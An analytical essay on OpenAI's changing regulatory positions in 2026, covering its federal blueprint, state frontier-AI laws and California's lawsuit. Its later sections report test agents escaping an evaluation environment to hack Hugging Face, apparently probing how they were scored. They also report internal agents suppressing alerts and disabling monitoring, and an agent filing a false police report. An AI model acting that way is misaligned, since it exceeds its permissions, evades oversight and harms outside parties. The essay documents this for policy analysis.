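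About seven weeks after its support for SB 3444 was reported, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law. The company wrote that liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". That position is hard to reconcile with support for SB 3444, which would have reduced accountability only for severe harms, though OpenAI could say that the bill's protection was conditional and therefore not a blanket one. In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) called the line on safe harbors a stance rather than a standard. Congress would still have to decide whether following the federal rules protects a company from liability or only counts as evidence that it took care.

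### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI released the blueprint on June 2, in a week when Altman was meeting congressional leaders. It asked Congress to build on the three state laws and to include at least seven things:

- evaluation of models for risks involving cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, misalignment and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI), with appropriate safeguards and an explanation of why any remaining risk is acceptable
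- public safety frameworks and transparency reports
- annual independent audits of large developers
- reports of critical safety incidents involving deployed models
- protection of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders
- protection for whistleblowers
- enforceable consequences for companies that don't comply

Much of this was already in the state laws, though only Illinois required the audit and New York had no whistleblower protections. OpenAI's evaluation and security duties go further than SB 53's because they would require the safeguards themselves, regardless of what a company committed to in its own framework. The incident duty is narrower in one respect, because the state laws also cover models that a company uses only internally.

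OpenAI's main addition was federal testing, which in March 2025 it had wanted to be voluntary. It now proposed that, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models should have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities, safeguards and overall risk, and recommend improvements. The developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty.

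The company argued that a new institution should take on duties gradually, and that evaluations should not discourage "iterative deployment" (releasing successive versions of a model). It also preferred several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper". In July Lehane added that defenders of critical infrastructure needed the most capable models quickly enough to stay ahead of attackers.

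OpenAI also wanted a civilian agency in charge. An executive order that week had created voluntary reviews and given the National Security Agency the job of evaluating models. Altman said the order "gets the balance right", but Lehane planned to lobby for CAISI, citing its sophisticated testing, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Dean Ball, who had been a little confused by the company's 2025 proposal, found the new one reasonable. He thought mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep the process from turning into a licensing regime.

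Khan objected that the evaluation requirement binds companies only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models. If several developers finish models in the same month and the agency falls behind, they can release them all unevaluated. She noted that a House draft implied funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have to compete with AI companies for the few people who can do the work.

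A deadline is still a good idea, because an agency that can delay a release indefinitely has a veto in practice. But if CAISI misses the deadline, the result could be a time-limited extension, as Khan suggested, rather than automatic permission. This would give CAISI a chance to finish and protect developers from endless delay.

Even a completed evaluation might not stop a dangerous release. The developer would have to disclose a bad result and might face liability later, but as Khan pointed out, neither would undo a catastrophe. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. OpenAI's blueprint went much further than its voluntary scheme of 2025, but it still asked for less than the licensing agency that Altman had proposed to senators in 2023.

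In return, Congress would preempt state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks", making the federal rules a ceiling. OpenAI wanted this only with the "comprehensive federal framework in place". Khan worried that Congress would preempt the state laws immediately while CAISI took years to develop its methods. This is a serious risk for the testing regime, but a smaller one for the duties that states already impose. Congress could copy the rules on publishing frameworks and reporting incidents, and have them take effect the day it preempts the state versions. Whether OpenAI's condition protects the public depends on whether "in place" means enacted or working.

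thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought that the document well exceeded expectations and could be the start of an acceptable deal, but doubted that the federal government would enforce it. He also feared that Congress might preempt every state law on frontier risk in exchange for modest transparency rules and then never return to the subject.

### How large the patchwork is

Lehane bases his case for matching state laws, and eventually a single federal law, on the problems he attributes to differing state laws. In July he wrote that they were hard for regulators to enforce, confused consumers and diverted developers' resources from safety.

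If an intruder copies the weights of a large developer's newest frontier model and nobody is hurt, the incident rules in California, New York and Illinois do not require the developer to report it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share a definition that counts unauthorized access to weights as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". All three have a 24-hour rule for imminent danger, but it applies only to events that already meet this definition.

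If the thief then uses the model in an attack that injures someone, and the developer finds out, the developer must report to all three states.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, no injury | No report | No report | No report |
| Who receives the report if someone is injured | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
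| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred or having reason to believe so | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Deadline for imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Annual, from 2028 |

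California's deadline is five times as long as the others, but the developer can meet all of them by writing one report within 72 hours and sending it to four offices. The states ask for nearly the same contents: the date, why the event qualifies and a short description. California and New York also ask whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and Illinois must include that question in the reporting form it creates.

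The audit requirement is a bigger difference. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit will cost money, but the auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, and all three states require such a framework. California and New York require no audit, so the Illinois requirement adds a burden but doesn't contradict their laws.

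The state laws also differ in smaller ways. New York and Illinois require large developers to file disclosure statements and help pay for the offices that oversee them, and Illinois requires some summaries in a machine-readable format. New York's regulator can also write further rules, so its requirements may diverge from California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described the law as "another unique state standard", whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the same core template in all three states. The second description is more accurate for the main duties. Lehane worried especially about start-ups, but New York and Illinois kept SB 53's revenue threshold, which exempts most start-ups from the frameworks and audits.

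The federal government could also remove most of the reporting differences without preempting state laws. SB 53 lets developers follow an approved federal standard instead of the state's reporting rules, and New York and Illinois both adopted versions of this provision. New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois would let a developer satisfy its whole Act this way, but only if the federal rules also require equivalent audits.

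The patchwork argument is stronger as a forecast than as a description of current state laws. CSIS describes a Michigan bill that would cover developers based on how much they spend on computing and let them decide whether and how to report incidents. If several states passed bills like that, companies would have a real problem. But reverse federalism is meant to prevent this by making state laws match, and the better it works, the less a federal ceiling would add.

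In the stolen-weights example, OpenAI's blueprint is stricter than all three state laws because it lists unauthorized access to sensitive model weights as a reportable incident even if no one is injured. The blueprint sets no deadline for reports and names no recipient, so Congress would have to supply both.

### The House draft and Leading the Future

Two days after the blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and could face penalties of up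 to $1 million a day.

A document from Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Their power to enforce the standards partly addresses thezvi's doubts about enforcement. After the three-year limit, Congress would have to return to the subject or let the states act again. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected that the bill would turn the current floor into a "federal ceiling". He is right about laws on model development, at least until the three years are up.

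Lehane wrote that no draft with a realistic chance of passing would be perfect, but called this one "a productive step forward" with many provisions worth supporting. He did not say which provisions he meant or whether OpenAI would accept preemption that expires, which its own blueprint did not propose.

Some of the AI industry's political spending conflicted with OpenAI's endorsements. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. According to Politico, the network's funders included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and it spent well over $1 million opposing the House campaign of the RAISE Act's lead sponsor.

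Politico attributes that money to Brockman, not to OpenAI. thezvi blurred the distinction when he wrote of the PACs that the company "supports". An executive's personal donations are not company policy, and OpenAI said in June that RAISE, Bores's law, should be part of the foundation for federal law. But a legislator considering sponsoring a similar bill could see that OpenAI praised the law and that its president helped fund the campaign against Bores.

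## Requests for stricter rules after the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment where OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of experimental models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it days later. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning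 and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

OpenAI had not released these models. Most of the rules that it and the states had been discussing take effect around a model's release, when a developer publishes its risk assessments or, under OpenAI's June blueprint, submits the model to CAISI. Those rules encourage developers to test for dangerous capabilities, and in this case such a test caused the damage. The complaint adds that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models while experimenting on them. Testers have a reason to do this, since they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try, but the model they test can then be more dangerous than the one released to the public.

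OpenAI did not have to tell California about any of this. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and its clause on models that deceive their developers excludes tests. OpenAI's blueprint would not have required a report either, because its incident reports were to cover only deployed models.

### The August request

In a LinkedIn post on August 21, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to amend SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, called OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law. The company wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose that organization's confidential information. It also wanted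 stronger cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had advocated a further duty in California. Developers would have to promptly notify another organization in writing if a model under development or evaluation circumvented that organization's security without authorization and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information.

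A duty to notify would not have helped Hugging Face, which knew about the attack before OpenAI did. A company can only report what it detects, so the monitoring requirement matters more. But monitoring can also fail. Boone reported that OpenAI disclosed in the fall that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is a reason to ask for both monitoring and security, as OpenAI did, and also to have someone outside the company check that the monitoring works. OpenAI's request, as reported, does not include such a check.

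The notice duty is also narrow. The complaint describes agents obtaining administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, and nobody outside the company would have received a notice about that. When the duty applies, the notice goes to the victim, not to the state or the public, and the victim may prefer to keep quiet. The duty would also miss some incidents that involve no hacking. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, presumably without a break-in.

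OpenAI was asking for a monitoring requirement that SB 53 does not contain. It would apply regardless of what a developer had promised in its safety framework, and it would apply during training, as several duties in SB 1047 would have.

California had little time to act on the request because the Legislature's regular session ended on August 31, ten days after the post. On September 9, Lehane still wrote that companies "should be required" to give the notice. He endorsed four California bills that day, but judging by his descriptions, none of them would add the requirement to SB 53.

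### Lehane's September article

In that article, Lehane called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do and asked Congress to pass it before adjourning. He pointed to the June blueprint for the details. The main change was a more urgent tone, with Lehane now writing that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

Lehane wanted the rules to bind only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and to spare start-ups, small developers and researchers "operating nowhere near the frontier". This doesn't settle whether the rules should cover a small company with a very dangerous model, which would qualify by capability but not by resources. Such companies may soon exist, since Lehane also predicted that dangerous capabilities would spread beyond a few laboratories and that open models would increasingly approach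 today's frontier. Newsom raised a similar problem when he vetoed SB 1047.

Lehane wrote that states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acted. In July he had warned states against adding much beyond safety frameworks, incident reports and audits. He still favored reverse federalism, but now added that harmonization did not mean freezing the requirements.

He then endorsed four bills that the Legislature had sent to Newsom:

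- SB 813, which sets up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors
- SB 1119, which would require age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by children and teenagers
- AB 1864, which would make companies that synthesize genes, and manufacturers of benchtop synthesis machines, follow federal screening standards

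Lehane wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these, without saying which, and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. SB 813 seems to have been the biggest concession of principle, because he repeated that OpenAI would rather have the federal government require independent technical assessments, so that one set of standards could cover assessors' qualifications and their access to sensitive information.

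Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The other two bills were still awaiting his decision. AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would give California its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI had made a similar argument about SB 1047 two years earlier.

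According to Xinhua, California's two new audit laws govern who may audit and how, and a "covered" audit is one that a company needs in order to comply with some other state law. SB 53 requires no audit, so frontier developers don't yet have to hire auditors, though the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could give that impression. The two laws would make an audit requirement easier to add later, which has some value, but they require very little of OpenAI now. AB 1864 also requires little of OpenAI, since the gene-synthesis industry would have to do the screening. Of the four, only SB 1119 would put substantial new duties on companies that make chatbots, and Lehane said it built on protections already in ChatGPT.

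Lehane said OpenAI required its new model, Astra, to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company, but he did not ask for a law requiring other developers to do the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* incorrectly listed mandatory alignment evaluations before deployment among OpenAI's requests to Congress.

The Next Web also noted that OpenAI was selective about which states it encouraged. OpenAI had said nothing about a proposal that week by Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions on AI companies, including a power to suspend them from operating in the state. The publication read OpenAI's policy and the spending of the super PAC backed by its president, Greg Brockman, as consistent if the question is which state rules to allow. That reading fits badly with the PAC's campaign against the sponsor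 of the RAISE Act, a law OpenAI praises.

### Why OpenAI asked for more

OpenAI says the risks became clearer, and considerable evidence supports this. The August request closely matches what went wrong in July: models under test, an outside victim, and inadequate monitoring by OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that Astra then reached a threshold at which OpenAI thought it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had better security. A company that cared only about appearances would probably not delay its own research.

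The break-in cannot explain why OpenAI started endorsing state laws, because the company had already backed Illinois's SB 315 in May and published the blueprint in June. It better explains what the company asked for in August. According to the complaint, OpenAI had already been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents were already out.

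A less flattering explanation is that expensive rules protect the companies that can afford to follow them. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a regulatory "moat" because newer developers would have to pay for safety staff, monitoring technology and internal committees. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work", used meaningful computing power and caused costly delays to research. Lehane had already raised the burden on small firms in his 2025 letter to Newsom. The Next Web similarly argued that rich laboratories already did everything on Lehane's list.

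OpenAI's answer, the exemption for small developers, is fairly good. If the new duties had the same revenue threshold as SB 53's heavier ones, they would fall on companies like Google, Meta and Anthropic, which can pay for monitoring. Kimura's objection holds only if the rules eventually reach smaller companies, or if California applies them to every developer that trains above the compute threshold. OpenAI might still gain an edge over its large rivals by making them buy what it has already bought. But Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, so they had reasons to spend the money anyway. Kimura thought the proposals might both help OpenAI and be necessary.

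OpenAI also had a reputation to repair. It made the request a month after announcing the break-in, in the same month that California opened a formal investigation (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A company that asks for stricter rules when there is little time left to pass them can look responsible with little risk of having to follow them. In his September article, Lehane never mentions Hugging Face and attributes the company's new positions to the growing capabilities of its models.

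OpenAI's voluntary disclosures offer one test of the reputational explanation. The company announced the break-in itself, published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that it then refused to give his investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, OpenAI was much more open about the widely known incident than about the others. The most likely explanation is that the break-in determined what OpenAI asked for, while public pressure strongly influenced when and how forcefully it asked. The argument that OpenAI wanted protection from competitors is weaker, at least while the exemption remains in place.

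### OpenAI under California law

In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. That dispute was about a released product and a published promise, which are what SB 53 mainly covers.

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on the state's behalf in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

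SB 53 could still play a part, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another law to show that a business practice was unlawful. But although SB 53 was California's law on frontier AI safety, the attorney general relied mainly on laws written long before frontier models existed in his case over the most serious known incident of its kind.

Boone reported that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by how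 many people a misleading statement reached. The court order is probably the greater threat to OpenAI, since it could give a judge a say in how the company runs its tests.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office. His point about other laboratories has some support, since four days earlier the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI under the same Unfair Competition Law. But it doesn't answer the claim of deception, because that claim depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing.

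Congress could preempt SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 and still leave OpenAI facing suits like Bonta's in any state with a similar law against unfair business practices. OpenAI's blueprint would displace state laws on frontier safety risks, and the House's June draft would bar state laws on model development. A general law on business practices is, on its face, neither kind, so Congress would have to write the ban more broadly to block such suits.

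### Washington after September

Congress did not pass the law Lehane wanted before the midterm elections in November. The White House instead obtained voluntary commitments in an accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The auditors might check the companies against minimum standards for internal controls, but those standards are not due until a month after the hiring deadline.

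The accord is faster than Illinois, where mandatory audits start in 2028, but it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it has broken no law. The accord does not meet the standard Lehane himself set in September.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. The new majority will have to decide whether a federal law should be a floor or a ceiling for state rules, and Lehane's September article gives little guidance on what OpenAI would accept. The article does not mention preemption, but it refers Congress to the blueprint, which asks for a ceiling on frontier safety rules. OpenAI did not withdraw that request in the article.

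If federal law set only a floor, California could amend SB 53 at any time to add the monitoring and notice duties that OpenAI requested in August. The blueprint's ceiling would probably prevent that, so Congress would have to write those duties into the federal law itself.
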